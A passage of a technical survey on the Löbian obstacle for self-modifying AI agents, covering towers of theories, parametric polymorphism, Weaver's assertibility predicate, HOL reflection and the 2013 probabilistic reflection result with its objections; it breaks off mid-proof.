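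Suppose T₀ were inconsistent. ZFC could verify this by calculation and would then prove its own consistency, so by Gödel's second theorem ZFC would be inconsistent too. Hence T₀ is consistent if ZFC is. The later theories are then consistent as well, because if Tₙ₊₁ were inconsistent, Tₙ would prove this by calculation while also proving that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent. All the extra axioms are therefore true.

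An agent that knows only that its successor's theory is consistent can still trust the successor's proofs of Π1 statements. Like PA, Tₙ₊₁ refutes every false Π1 statement, so it would be inconsistent if it also proved one. Since Tₙ proves that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent, it also proves that every Π1 theorem of Tₙ₊₁ is true. "The AI never destroys the world" is a Π1 statement if a program can compute the state of the world at each time. This kind of trust doesn't extend to "Somebody eventually presses the button", which no finite wait can refute, so an agent can't use it to justify leaving the button to its successor.

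Each theory on the list is slightly weaker than the one before it, since Tₙ proves that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent and Tₙ₊₁ does not prove this itself. But all of them contain PA, and their proof-theoretic ordinals, one standard measure of strength, are constant from some point on. This is because the ordinals never rise along the list and can't fall forever.

A theory is 1-consistent if it is consistent with every true Π1 statement. Łełyk and Walsh describe an endless list of 1-consistent theories that a program can write out, in which each theory proves the next one 1-consistent. A theory is 2-consistent if it is consistent with every true statement of the form "for every x there is a y such that x and y pass a given computable test". Pakhomov and Walsh proved that no program can write out an endless list of 2-consistent theories in which each theory proves the next one 2-consistent.

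This again follows from Gödel's second theorem. The statement "For every n there is a proof in Tₙ that Tₙ₊₁ is 2-consistent" has the form just described, so if such a list existed, the statement would be true and we could add it to T₀ without contradiction. The enlarged theory would prove that a list of the same kind exists, starting at T₁. So the assumption that such a list exists implies its own consistency, and by Gödel's theorem any assumption that does this is inconsistent.

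### Goals that a finite calculation can refute

To use Fallenstein's list, an agent needs its goal in Π1 form. A comparison of expected utility over an endless future does not obviously have that form, but Fallenstein and Soares found a way to rewrite it. Let U(a, t), a number between 0 and 1, be the expected utility in round t if the agent now takes action a, and let f be the fallback action. The discount factors γ₀, γ₁, γ₂, ... are positive and have a finite sum. The agent takes action a only with a proof that

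γ₀U(a, 0) + γ₁U(a, 1) + ... ≥ γ₀U(f, 0) + γ₁U(f, 1) + ...

This is equivalent to the claim that, for all N and M,

γ₀U(a, 0) + ... + γ_N U(a, N) + (γ_{N+1} + γ_{N+2} + ...) ≥ γ₀U(f, 0) + ... + γ_M U(f, M).

The left side is the most that a could be worth, given its first N + 1 rounds, and the right side is the least that f could be worth, given its first M + 1. The first inequality implies the second because no round's utility is below 0 or above 1. The converse holds because the sum in brackets shrinks to 0 as N grows. If the utilities, the factors and the sum of the factors are computable fractions, a program can check each pair N, M, so the claim is Π1.

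For example, let the factors be 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. If a yields nothing in round 0, it is worth at most 1/2. If f yields 1 in each of its first two rounds, it is worth at least 3/4, so two rounds are enough to refute the claim that a is at least as good as f.

Fallenstein and Soares report, without giving all the details, that agents can justify an unlimited series of rewrites in this way, but only if they care less and less about later rounds. The method therefore does not work for a goal such as having the button pressed, no matter when.

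### One theory with an unknown number in it

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's draft also contains a method that lets all the agents share one theory. They called it parametric polymorphism. It adds to a theory T, such as PA, a symbol κ for a natural number whose size the axioms leave open, and the schema

if κ > 0 and T proves φ(κ), then φ(κ − 1),

where T now includes the schema itself. We can check that T is consistent by giving κ a value. If κ is 0, the new axioms hold trivially. If all the axioms hold when κ is n, then so do all the theorems of T. So whenever T proves φ(κ), φ(n) is true, which is what the schema requires when κ is n + 1. By induction, κ can have any value.

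Suppose an agent at time t acts only on a proof that the world will stay safe until time t + κ. Its successor, which acts one step later, needs a proof that the world will stay safe until t + 1 + κ. When the parent reasons about that proof, the schema makes it replace κ with κ − 1, so it can conclude only that the world will stay safe until t + κ, which is what it has to show. (If κ is 0, the parent only has to show that the world is safe now.) The parent can therefore approve the successor, which can approve another agent in the same way.

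Since κ can be any number, someone who studies the agents from outside can conclude that they keep the world safe for any length of time. The agents can't conclude this themselves, because T does not even prove that κ is greater than 0. It is also unclear what an agent would mean by κ, or why it should want the world to be safe until time t + κ in particular.

### Acting on a proof that there is a proof

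Weaver's simplest suggestion changes the rule for acting but not the theory. An agent may act if it proves in PA that the action is safe, or that PA proves the action is safe, or that PA proves that PA proves this, and so on to any depth. Suppose an automated prover displays a lemma A, and the agent can establish that the prover uses PA. The agent then knows that A is provable in PA. If it can also prove that A implies the action is safe, it can prove that the action's safety is provable, and it may act without going through the proof of A.

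*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* describes two cases that this rule misses. An agent might prove "either A is true or PA proves A" but be unable to prove either half at any depth. Or it might prove "for every n, PA proves A(n)" but be unable to prove "for every n, A(n)" at any depth. For instance, PA proves that, for every n, PA proves "n does not code a proof of 0 = 1". If n codes no such proof, PA can verify this by calculation, and if n does code one, PA proves everything. But the statement that no number codes such a proof is the consistency of PA.

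Fallenstein and Yudkowsky noticed another gap. If the prover follows Weaver's rule too and displays A without the depth at which it established A, the agent knows only that some such depth exists, so it can't act. Fallenstein came to think the agent is right not to act, and explained why with a parable.

A student tells you a surprising theorem. She has not seen a proof, but her advisor assured her that it is true, and she has checked that her advisor reasons exactly as she does and asserts nothing without first establishing it. The advisor learned the theorem from an earlier advisor, who learned it from another, and so on without end, in a world that has always existed. Everyone in the chain has checked the person before them, but nobody has proved the theorem.

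This can't happen if everyone has to pass on a depth along with the theorem. Someone who hears it with a depth of 1,584 must report a depth of at least 1,585. As we go back along the chain, the depth therefore falls at every link, so after finitely many links we reach a person who proved the theorem. The level also falls in the tower of theories, but there the theories get weaker as it does, whereas here everyone uses PA.

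Weaver adds a predicate "assertible" to the language to cover the missed cases. Every sentence A implies that A is assertible, but the converse is not an axiom. An agent may act on "A is assertible" whenever it may act on A. For sentences that contain the new predicate, Weaver uses intuitionistic logic, which does not assume that either a sentence or its negation holds. The system proves that all its own theorems are assertible, and even that its own consistency is assertible. If the underlying arithmetical axioms are true, it never proves that a false arithmetical sentence is assertible. The drawback is that an agent acts on claims whose truth it may be unable to infer.

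This still covers only assistants that prove theorems. For successors that act, Weaver introduces numbers κ₁, κ₂, κ₃, ... with κ₁ = κ₂ + 1, κ₂ = κ₃ + 1, and so on. Agent i must prove that its action implies the statement "the goal is achieved" with "it is assertible that" placed in front κᵢ times. Any finite set of these equations has a solution in the natural numbers, so the full set is consistent, even though no natural numbers satisfy all the equations at once, because κ₁ would have to be larger than every natural number. The count can therefore fall forever, unlike the depth in the parable. Weaver admits that the system is nonstandard and doubts that the problem, as Yudkowsky and Herreshoff posed it, has a standard solution.

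### Reflection in a working proof checker

Fallenstein and Kumar (2015), in *Proof-producing reflection for HOL*, implemented a reflection principle in HOL4, a program for writing and checking proofs in higher-order logic. Their software works with a copy of the logic inside the logic and produces theorems of the form "if the inner copy proves φ, then φ". To get these theorems, they had to assume that a collection of objects exists that is large enough to serve as a model of the inner logic, which essentially means assuming a strongly inaccessible cardinal. The inner copy cannot use the same assumption to justify a further copy inside itself.

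To allow repeated use, they assume an infinite hierarchy of inaccessible cardinals and apply a technique called model polymorphism. A reviewer for the funder Open Philanthropy explains in *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) that if the inner logic can prove a formula by assuming n inaccessible cardinals, the formula is true provided that n + 1 of them exist. So here, too, a number falls by one at each step, in this case the number of cardinals assumed.

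### What a probabilistic version might look like

These methods suggest three approaches for agents that reason with probabilities. An agent could accept another reasoner's conclusions only if they come with a count that decreases each time they are passed on, so that every belief traces back to someone's evidence. It could trust its successor only about claims that a finite observation could refute. Or it could accept a small loss of confidence at each handover instead of dropping to a weaker theory.

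The last idea depends on how the losses add up. The chance that something goes wrong at some handover is at most the sum of the chances at each. If an agent allows a loss of ε at each of n handovers, the total is nε, which for ε = 0.01 reaches 1 after 100 handovers and leaves the agent with no guarantee. If the losses are instead ε/2, ε/4, ε/8 and so on, the total after n handovers is ε(1 − 1/2ⁿ), which is less than ε for a chain of any length.

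However, the thirtieth agent may then lose only about one part in 100 billion. Losses of ε/(k(k + 1)) at the k-th handover (ε/2, ε/6, ε/12 and so on) also total less than ε, and allow about one part in 100,000 at the thirtieth. This arithmetic illustrates the idea but does not show how to build such a system. The agents would have to establish by their own reasoning that their successors stay within these limits, and self-reference might prevent that.

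Fallenstein did a similar calculation in MIRI's interview *Benja Fallenstein on the Löbian Obstacle to Self-Modifying Systems* (2013). An AI would have a 99% chance of keeping its goals through billions of rewrites if the risk per rewrite were less than one in 100 billion. The interviewer raised Jacob Steinhardt's suggestion of using martingales, random processes that can give bounds on the chance of failure over very long periods. Fallenstein accepted that this would allow slightly larger risks at some steps, but thought that most steps would still require extreme confidence. Experiments could not provide that confidence, because nobody can test in advance how a rewrite will turn out once the AI has become far more powerful.

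### Do the results matter for agents that use probabilities?

Fallenstein did not expect a real AI to find a mathematical proof that its actions would turn out well, but gave two reasons for studying proofs anyway. The first was that an AI would need extreme confidence over many rewrites of its own code, which Yudkowsky had also stressed. It could prove how its code would run on an ideal computer, and use probabilities for faults such as a cosmic ray hitting a transistor. The second was that arguments like Tarski's also defeat simple ways of reasoning with probabilities, so the problem was unlikely to go away by itself.

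In an online discussion of theoretical discovery later in 2013, Steinhardt was not convinced and wanted a concrete example in which the obstacle mattered. Steinhardt thought experience with program verification suggested that it didn't. Programmers regularly prove facts about programs, although no program can decide such facts in every case. Their tools sometimes return "unsure", and an AI that got this result for one change to its code could try a different one. Steinhardt also pointed out that people predict their own behaviour reasonably well without running into Löb's theorem.

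As Fallenstein pointed out in reply to the argument from verification, the first AI in a long series can't examine the code of the millionth, which much more capable systems will have designed. It needs a general argument that an AI which accepts only proofs of safety will build safe successors. The Löbian obstacle arises because that argument requires the soundness schema, not because safe programs are too complicated to check.

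Steinhardt's point about people is harder to answer. Fallenstein imagined a simulated human brain that tries to edit itself billions of times, using ordinary care. Fallenstein expected it either to lose its values or stop working, or to give up on making that many edits because it could not be confident enough that each was safe. For most of the edits, Fallenstein knew of no way to reach that confidence except formally verified proofs. Steinhardt thought there was probably some way of reasoning, closer to a person's than to formal logic, that avoids Löb's theorem and is safe enough. Neither had any evidence about such a long series of edits. Christiano, who also took part, argued that the question was worth studying even if people manage such reasoning, since no known formal framework captured how a reasoner can conclude that its decisions are good because its beliefs are accurate.

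In December 2013, a reader of the thesis advisor parable objected that even a tiny chance of error in the prover would undermine both the obstacle and the solutions. Fallenstein agreed that the problems might disappear under probabilistic reasoning but saw no reason to think this overwhelmingly likely. In 2014, Fallenstein and Soares were more confident that many features of their analysis would have analogues outside formal proof. By then they had an example, since a form of the button argument also worked against the 2013 probabilistic logic. This example is better evidence than either side had offered before, though it concerns only one system.

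The reviewers Open Philanthropy consulted in 2016 were divided. One outside expert knew of no earlier system that supported an arbitrarily deep tower of reflection in a general-purpose proof checker, and recommended supporting further work. But the expert noted that Fallenstein and Kumar had not tried their method on an actual self-updating program, and apparently had not built a proof checker that runs inside the logic.

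Two internal reviewers doubted that the obstacle would affect real AI systems. One thought it was probably not a problem for probabilistic reasoners that judge their own reliability by the same kinds of evidence as people do, but accepted that others could reasonably disagree. The other expected future systems to rely mostly on heuristics and use logic only occasionally. Even for an agent that proves theorems, this reviewer saw easier solutions, such as adding reflection axioms up to any finite depth. This is the tower of theories again, and it is reasonable in practice because a tower with a trillion levels would allow a trillion rewrites.

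Stuart Armstrong had objected more directly in 2013 that the Löbian obstacle does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities. But Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) point out in *Understanding Trust* that he did not prove that such agents would approve successors like themselves.

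## A probability function that can speak of itself (2013)

Determining whether the Löbian obstacle affects a probabilistic reasoner first requires a language in which the reasoner can describe its own beliefs. Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihaly Barasz provided one in *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic*, posted as a draft in March 2013. They added a symbol for probability to an ordinary logical language and proved that sentences containing the symbol can describe the reasoner's actual probabilities with an error smaller than any positive fraction.

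Christiano brought the idea to a week-long MIRI workshop. Yudkowsky recalls in the announcement, *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, that the four of them showed that one version after another was unworkable, and found a promising one only on an extra day after the workshop's planned end. Christiano presented the result at Harvard that October, according to MIRI's *Probabilistic Metamathematics and the Definability of Truth* (2013).

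MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* gives reasons for wanting an alternative to logicians' existing responses to Tarski's theorem. Tarski's own solution requires a new, richer language to talk about truth in the previous one. Other theories treat some sentences, such as the liar, as neither true nor false. But their languages have no predicate for picking out these undefined sentences, and nothing limits how many there are. Many harmless statements about the language itself end up undefined along with the paradoxes.

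A probability carries more information than the label "undefined". One reader of the announcement asked whether it would do just as well to give provable sentences 1, refutable sentences 0 and all others 1/2. Another answered with three statements that ZF (ZFC without the axiom of choice) neither proves nor refutes: the axiom of choice is false; it is true and the continuum hypothesis is false; both are true. Each would get 1/2, but the statements exclude one another, so their probabilities can't add up to 3/2.

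### What the new symbol can express

Let L be a language that can refer to its own sentences by their code numbers and can express statements about fractions. Let T be a consistent theory in L, such as PA or ZFC. The language L′ is L with one more symbol, P. For every sentence φ of L′, including those that contain P, L′ also has the sentence P('φ') < 0.3, and similar sentences for other fractions and for "greater than". The axioms of T do not contain P, so T does not restrict the values of P.

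The reasoner's beliefs are a function that assigns each sentence φ of L′ a number P(φ), called the outer probability. The inner probability, written with quotation marks as P('φ'), is the probability of φ as expressed in the reasoner's own language.

The outer function has to be coherent and give every axiom of T probability 1. The draft shows that every coherent function amounts to a distribution over complete descriptions of a world. One can draw such a description at random by going through all the sentences in some order. Whenever the sentences accepted so far leave the next one open, one accepts it with its conditional probability given those sentences, and accepts its negation with the remaining probability. The final collection contains φ with probability P(φ). Readers of *Walkthrough of "Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic"* noticed a small gap here. The draft's three axioms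 for coherence did not force "φ and ψ" to have the same probability as "ψ and φ", so one has to add that logically equivalent sentences get equal probabilities.

Coherence alone does not connect the inner probabilities to the outer ones. A coherent reasoner could give φ probability 1 and yet be certain that P('φ') is 0. The outer reflection principle rules this out. For every sentence φ of L′ and all fractions a and b,

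if a < P(φ) < b, then P(a < P('φ') < b) = 1.

For example, if the reasoner gives φ probability 0.7, the reasoner is certain that P('φ') lies between 0.69 and 0.71, and also between 0.6999 and 0.7001. But the principle does not make the reasoner certain that P('φ') is exactly 0.7.

The contrapositive has non-strict bounds:

if P(a ≤ P('φ') ≤ b) > 0, then a ≤ P(φ) ≤ b.

To derive it, suppose P(φ) is greater than b. Then P(φ) lies between b and 2, so the reasoner is certain that P('φ') also does, and it gives the sentence a ≤ P('φ') ≤ b probability 0. The same argument works if P(φ) is less than a. So if the reasoner gives a claim of this form any positive probability, the claim is true of its outer probabilities. One reader thought this was the strangest feature of the logic.

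### Why exact self-knowledge is contradictory

It would be simpler to require that the reasoner know its probabilities exactly: if P(φ) = x, then P(P('φ') = x) = 1. Campbell-Moore (2016), in *Self-Referential Probability*, notes that this harmless-looking principle conflicts with the axioms of probability. To see why, use the diagonal lemma to find a sentence G for which T proves

G ↔ P('G') < 0.3.

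Yudkowsky's version of G in English is "You assign this statement a probability less than 30%." Let x be the probability of G. If x is below 0.3, the reasoner is certain that P('G') is below 0.3 and therefore certain of G, so x is 1, which is a contradiction. If x is 0.3 or more, the reasoner is certain that P('G') is 0.3 or more and therefore certain that G is false, so x is 0, which is also a contradiction.

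Even exact knowledge of one's own certainties leads to a contradiction if the reasoner's theory asserts it as an axiom. *Axioms for typefree subjective probability* (2022) adds to a minimal theory of probability the axiom that whatever has probability 1 also has probability 1 of having probability 1. Let λ be a sentence equivalent to "λ does not have probability 1". If λ had probability 1, the axiom would give probability 1 to "λ has probability 1" as well. That sentence is equivalent to ¬λ, and λ and ¬λ cannot both have probability 1. The theory therefore proves that λ does not have probability 1, which is equivalent to λ. Since everything the theory proves has probability 1, λ has probability 1, which is a contradiction.

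Even with open intervals, the implication can hold in only one direction. Suppose that a < P(φ) < b held exactly when the reasoner was certain that a < P('φ') < b. Let λ be a sentence equivalent to P('λ') < 1. If P(λ) were less than 1, the reasoner would be certain that P('λ') < 1 and therefore certain of λ, so P(λ) would be 1. Hence P(λ) is 1. But then the reasoner is certain of λ, and therefore certain that P('λ') < 1, so the reverse implication makes P(λ) less than 1, which is a contradiction.

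### The 30% sentence

With the one-way principle, the same kind of argument shows that P(G) must be 0.3. If P(G) were above 0.3, the reasoner would be certain that P('G') is above 0.3 and would give G probability 0. If P(G) were below 0.3, the reasoner would be certain that P('G') is below 0.3 and would give G probability 1.

No contradiction follows from this value. For every positive fraction ε, P(G) lies between 0.3 − ε and 0.3 + ε, so the reasoner is certain that P('G') does too. That leaves open whether P('G') is below 0.3. By the definition of G, the probability that P('G') is below 0.3 equals the probability of G, which is 0.3. So the reasoner gives probability 0.3 to P('G') being a tiny bit below 0.3, and 0.7 to its being 0.3 or a tiny bit above. It is certain, for example, that P('G') is greater than 0.2999 and less than 0.30001, and is unsure only how P('G') compares with 0.3 itself.

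A commenter was reminded of an experiment with a NOT gate, an electronic component that outputs a high voltage when its input is low and a low voltage when its input is high. The commenter connected the output to the input and half expected the gate to switch back and forth, but it settled at a voltage in between.

### Why such a function exists

So far we have only assumed that some function satisfies the principle for every sentence at once. The proof that one exists is easier to follow if we start with G alone.

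Suppose a first reasoner has beliefs Q and gives G probability q. A second reasoner uses the symbol P to refer to Q, and is certain of every true statement that places a value of Q strictly between two fractions. If q is below 0.3, the second reasoner gives G probability 1, and if q is above 0.3, it gives G probability 0. If q is exactly 0.3, those statements don't determine whether G is true, so the second reasoner may give it any probability from 0 to 1.

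The graph of the second reasoner's probability for G against q is a horizontal line at height 1, then a vertical segment at q = 0.3, then a horizontal line at height 0. It meets the diagonal, where both reasoners give G the same probability, at q = 0.3. If self-knowledge were exact, the vertical segment would shrink to a single point at height 0, and the graph would jump from above the diagonal to below it without touching it.

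The full proof does this for all sentences of L′ together.

1. Let A be the set of all coherent functions on L′ that give the axioms of T probability 1. A is not empty, because T has a model, and we can give 1 to every sentence true in that model and 0 to the rest. A is convex: if we mix two of its members in fixed proportions, the result is again coherent. It is also compact, which means here that every infinite sequence in A has a subsequence whose values settle down on every sentence, with a limit that is again in A.
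2. For each Q in A, the reflection axioms of Q are the sentences a < P('φ') < b for which a < Q(φ) < b. Let f(Q) be the set of all members of A that give every reflection axiom of Q probability 1.
3. f(Q) is never empty. Any finite number of reflection axioms mention only finitely many values of the symbol P, and they restrict each value to an open interval around the corresponding value of Q. We can choose a fraction in each interval, and T has no objection because its axioms don't mention P. So every finite part of the reflection axioms is consistent with T. By the compactness theorem of logic, T is consistent with all of them together, and a model of the whole collection gives us a member of f(Q), as in step 1.
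4. f(Q) is convex, because a mixture of two functions that give a sentence probability 1 also gives it probability 1.
5. f has a closed graph. This means that if Q₁, Q₂, Q₃, ... converge to Q, and P₁, P₂, P₃, ... converge to P, and each Pₙ is in f(Qₙ), then P is in f(Q). To check it, suppose a < Q(φ) < b. Since the inequalities are strict, a < Qₙ(φ) < b for all large n. So Pₙ gives a < P('φ') < b probability 1 for all large n, and the limit P does too.

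Kakutani's fixed-point theorem applies here. If A is non-empty, convex and compact, and f has a closed graph and assigns to each point of A a non-empty convex subset of A, then some point P is in f(P). Such a P assigns probability 1 to its own reflection axioms, which is the outer reflection principle. Kakutani proved the theorem for finite-dimensional spaces, but A has infinitely many dimensions, one for each sentence. Commenters pointed out later versions of the theorem that cover this case.

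Step 5 would fail with closed intervals, because the values Qₙ(φ) could approach a from below without reaching it. Another commenter suggested that closed intervals might let the implication hold in both directions, and was told that the authors had tried them without success. G shows that they can't work. Since 0.3 lies in the closed interval from 0.3 to 1, a reasoner with P(G) = 0.3 would have to be certain that P('G') is at least 0.3. It would then be certain that G is false, which contradicts P(G) = 0.3.

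### Many solutions, each with infinitely small errors

Kakutani's theorem does not guarantee that P is unique, and many such functions exist. *Meditations on Löb's theorem and probabilistic logic*, a 2014 blog post, looks at truth-teller sentences, such as a sentence H equivalent to P('H') > 0.3. If P(H) is above 0.3, the reasoner is certain of H, and if it is below 0.3, the reasoner is certain that H is false. P(H) can therefore be 0, 0.3 or 1. The post finds no obvious way to narrow these values down further, and none exists, because the fixed-point proof still works if we restrict A to the functions that give H any one of them. The logic therefore only partly determines the probability of a truth-teller sentence, although it fixes that of a liar sentence.

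The tiny errors in the reasoner's picture of itself are infinitesimals, positive numbers smaller than 1/n for every ordinary n. A commenter used a sentence Z equivalent to P('Z') = 0 to show that they are unavoidable. If P(Z) were positive, it would be greater than some 1/n. The reasoner would then be certain that P('Z') is greater than 1/n and hence that Z is false, so P(Z) would be 0, a contradiction. So P(Z) is 0, and the reasoner is certain that Z is false, which means that P('Z') is not 0. But it is also certain that P('Z') is less than 1/2, less than 1/3, and so on. So with probability 1, P('Z') is an infinitesimal in the world the reasoner's language describes. If T is a theory like ZFC, that world also contains "infinite" natural numbers, since some natural number in it must be larger than 1 divided by the infinitesimal. For theories of arithmetic, *Reflective probability distributions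 and standard models of arithmetic* weakens the symbol P from a function with exact values to a three-place relation that approximates the function as closely as one likes.

Self-reference also prevents the reasoner from ever settling on one complete description of the world. An author guessed this in the discussion, and the same commenter sketched a proof. Let φ be any sentence with positive probability, and choose a fraction p between one third and two thirds of P(φ). The diagonal lemma gives a sentence S equivalent to

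φ and P('φ and S') < p.

If P(φ and S) were below p, the reasoner would be certain that P('φ and S') < p, so "φ and S" would have the same probability as φ, which is more than p. If P(φ and S) were above p, the reasoner would be certain that S is false, so "φ and S" would have probability 0. Both cases are contradictions, so P(φ and S) is exactly p, and S divides φ into two parts that each have less than two thirds of its probability. We can keep dividing each part in the same way. After n divisions, a complete theory in L′ falls within only one of the parts, so its probability is less than (2/3)ⁿ. Since this holds for every n, its probability is 0.

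### How much of Tarski's theorem remains

Yudkowsky's announcement called the result a possible triumph over Tarski's theorem, and the draft concludes that the theorem is in some sense an artifact of demanding infinite precision. Both descriptions need some qualification, because L′ still has no predicate True for which True('φ') ↔ φ holds for every φ. The draft replaces truth with probability, and a liar sentence can have an intermediate probability.

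The closest thing to a truth predicate in L′ would be P('φ') = 1, and it fails on the sentence λ that is equivalent to P('λ') < 1. The reasoner gives λ probability 1 but is certain that P('λ') is not 1. One reader objected that the logic is therefore certain of something false, since λ is false when read as a statement about the outer probabilities. Christiano replied that one shouldn't expect good behaviour from exact statements, because P can be wrong about itself by an infinitesimal amount. This removes the apparent contradiction, but Christiano thereby accepts that some of the reasoner's exact beliefs about itself are wrong, even though its beliefs about itself are accurate to any finite precision. The reasoner also does not believe the general reflection principle, although that principle is true of it.

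Accurate self-description also does not guarantee true beliefs. Adding the false axiom that PA is inconsistent to PA gives a consistent theory. The 2013 theorem also applies to this theory, where it yields a reasoner that describes its own probabilities to any finite precision but is certain of a falsehood about numbers. The theorem does show that a reasoner in classical logic can speak about all its own probabilities, including those of paradoxical sentences, without contradiction.

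Philosophers had already considered a related theory of truth that uses Łukasiewicz logic, in which sentences have degrees of truth between 0 and 1. According to *Infinitesimally False*, Hartry Field called it the most successful theory considered up to that point in his book *Saving Truth from Paradox*, but gave it up because Greg Restall had shown that a version with quantifiers must be ω-inconsistent. *Infinitesimally False* argues that Field gave up too soon.

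### Objections on publication

Mathematicians and other readers began checking the draft as soon as it appeared, and one found that its main theorem was trivial as stated. The theorem required reflection only for sentences of L, which do not contain P. To satisfy it, we can take any model of T and assign probability 1 to the sentences of L that are true in it and 0 to the others. P is then a truth predicate for L inside the richer language L′, much as in Tarski's solution. The reader suspected that the draft had solved the problem by tacitly introducing a metalanguage.

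The fault was a missing prime mark in the statement, which the authors corrected. The proof already covered all sentences of L′. The corrected theorem isn't trivial, because G rules out any P whose values are all 0 or 1. It also partly resolves the suspicion about a metalanguage, because the sentences that contain P and the sentences they describe now belong to the same language. But the reader had also complained that nothing in the draft makes P definable in L, and the correction doesn't change that. P is still an extra symbol, linked to the outer function only by infinitely many reflection axioms, each with probability 1.

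Another reader worried that the reflection principle's implication runs in only one direction. Some theories of truth keep only the implication from φ to True('φ') in Tarski's equivalence, and too many sentences tend to come out true in them, sometimes both a sentence and its negation. The reflection principle seemed to have the same form, and the reader asked what would prevent someone from satisfying it trivially by giving every statement of the form a < P('φ') < b probability 1.

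Coherence prevents this, an author replied. P is a function symbol, so P('φ') has only one value, and a coherent reasoner can't be certain both that it is above 0.5 and that it is below 0.5. The contrapositive also gives a link in the other direction. If the reasoner is certain that x < P('φ') < y, then x ≤ P(φ) ≤ y. The two agreed that the reasoner still accepts slightly too many strict inequalities about itself and slightly too few non-strict ones, and that these two errors are consistent with each other. The author compared this to software, where programmers also don't rely on exact comparisons of decimal numbers. A third commenter would have accepted the small error if someone proved that it was impossible to do better. The contradiction from λ proves this for an arrow in both directions.

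Another objection was that the axioms of T can't mention P, since T is a theory in L. PA then has no induction axiom for properties that involve probabilities, and ZFC does not guarantee a set of all the numbers n for which the n-th sentence has probability above 1/2. The commenter who raised this proposed allowing axioms that mention P as long as T stays consistent with the reflection axioms of every coherent function, which is all that step 3 of the proof requires. Induction in PA meets this condition because it holds for every property of the ordinary numbers, including properties defined from an arbitrary function P. An author at first thought the proposal was for a stronger principle, under which every condition defines a set. That principle would fail, because a set of all sets that are not members of themselves would have to be a member of itself with probability exactly 1/2, and most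 coherent functions do not give it that value. After the commenter explained that the proposal covered only the usual axioms of ZFC, the author agreed that it would probably work.

The reflection principle may also be too weak to guide decisions. Suppose the sentence K is equivalent to P('K') < 0.1, which makes its probability 0.1. An agent can choose option A, which pays 10 if K is false and nothing if K is true, or option B, which always pays 5. Option A is worth 9 on average. A reader argued that some coherent, reflective P nevertheless makes the agent choose B, because the agent believes that K would probably be true if it chose A. The agent is certain that it won't choose A, and the reflection principle does not constrain beliefs conditional on something with probability 0. Another commenter had met similar problems and tentatively drew the same conclusion about agents that judge each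 action by what they would expect if they took it. The agent loses 4 units on average, so this weakness is not a matter of infinitesimal errors.

### Can anything compute it?

The 2013 proof shows that a reflective P exists but gives no method for calculating its values. No program can approximate a coherent P to within 1/4, whether or not P is reflective, so P can at best be computable in the limit. This means that for each sentence, a program produces a series of guesses that converge to the right value, but nobody can tell from the output how close the current guess is.

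Coherence alone is achievable in this sense. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (2026) uses Solomon Feferman's 1960 observation that PA can define complete consistent extensions of itself. The function that gives 1 to the sentences of such an extension and 0 to all others is coherent, and mixtures of such functions can take values between 0 and 1. Tarski's theorem does not rule this out, because the extension may contain false sentences. It would if the function also had to satisfy the Gaifman condition.

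*A limit-computable, self-reflective distribution*, a post on work with Sam Eisenstat, adds reflection. It removes the extra symbol and looks for a formula in the original language that defines a distribution with accurate beliefs about itself, as defined by that formula. Step 3 of the 2013 proof can then fail, because T may prove facts about the distribution's values that contradict the reflection axioms of some Q, which would make f(Q) empty.

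The solution is a definition that begins by searching for a proof in T that the distribution does not have some particular finite set of values. If the search finds one, the distribution takes exactly those values. T could verify this by following the search, and would then prove both that the distribution has the values and that it doesn't. So if T is consistent, the search never finds a proof, T rules out no finite set of values, and f(Q) is never empty. The fixed-point argument then works. To produce an actual solution, the definition builds a complete theory that describes a reflective distribution and rounds away the infinitesimals. A program could carry out this construction if it had a halting oracle, an imaginary device that determines whether any given program eventually stops, so the distribution is computable in the limit.

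However, T can prove hardly anything about the distribution beyond what holds of coherent distributions in general. The post describes this as a real loss, since the point of having a definition was to let an agent reason about its own beliefs. One commenter was less concerned, arguing that an agent could observe its own probabilities and update on them as it would on any other fact, as long as the distribution does not assign probability 1 to falsehoods about itself.

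## Löb's theorem fails but endless postponement returns (2013 to 2015)

The 2013 theorem shows that a reasoner can describe its own probabilities without contradiction. An agent that rewrites itself must also rely on conclusions that a successor with the same beliefs will reach. If the agent reasons by proof, Löb's theorem prevents this. Soon after the draft appeared, people began to ask whether Löb's theorem has a counterpart for probabilities. Demski and colleagues credit Stuart Armstrong with observing in 2013 that it doesn't.

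### Löb's proof with small errors

Let □ₐφ stand for P('φ') ≥ 1 − a. With a = 0.01, for example, it expresses that φ has probability at least 0.99. "Certain" means "gives probability 1". The counterpart of Löb's theorem would then be, for each a below 1:

If the reasoner is certain of □ₐQ → Q, then it is certain of Q.

Löb's proof used three derivability conditions. In their probabilistic forms below, the errors e and s can be as small as we like but not zero.

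- D1: if the reasoner is certain of A, then it is certain of □ₑA.
- D2: the reasoner is certain of □ₐ(A → B) → (□ₛA → □ₐ₊ₛB).
- D3: the reasoner is certain of □ₐA → □ₑ□ₐ₊ₛA.

The 2013 logic satisfies D1 because, by outer reflection, if P(A) is 1, the reasoner is certain that P('A') is above 1 − e. It also satisfies D3. If P(A) is below 1 − a, the reasoner is certain that □ₐA is false, so D3 holds trivially. Otherwise P(A) is greater than 1 − a − s, so the reasoner is certain of □ₐ₊ₛA. By D1, it is then certain that P('□ₐ₊ₛA') is above 1 − e, so D3 holds in this case too.

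D2 is less clear, because it requires the reasoner to know that its own probabilities obey the axioms of probability, which the 2013 theorem does not guarantee. In the 2013 discussion, one commenter confirmed D1 for the new logic but couldn't tell whether D2 held. But if we allow one more small error and write □ₐ₊ₛ₊ₑB at the end, D2 follows from outer reflection in the same way as D3. D2 also holds as written under a stronger version of the theorem, in which the reasoner is certain of its own coherence.

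Now we can try to repeat Löb's proof. Suppose the reasoner is certain that if Q has probability at least 0.9, then Q is true. Use the diagonal lemma to find a sentence L equivalent to

P('L') ≥ 0.95 → Q.

The reasoner can argue about its own probabilities as follows.

1. Suppose L has probability at least 0.951.
2. L implies "if P('L') ≥ 0.95, then Q", so by D1 and D2 this conditional has probability at least 0.951, minus a tiny error.
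3. By D3, "P('L') ≥ 0.95" has probability 1, minus a tiny error.
4. By D2, Q has probability at least 0.951, minus a few tiny errors, which is more than 0.9.
5. By the assumption about Q, Q is true.

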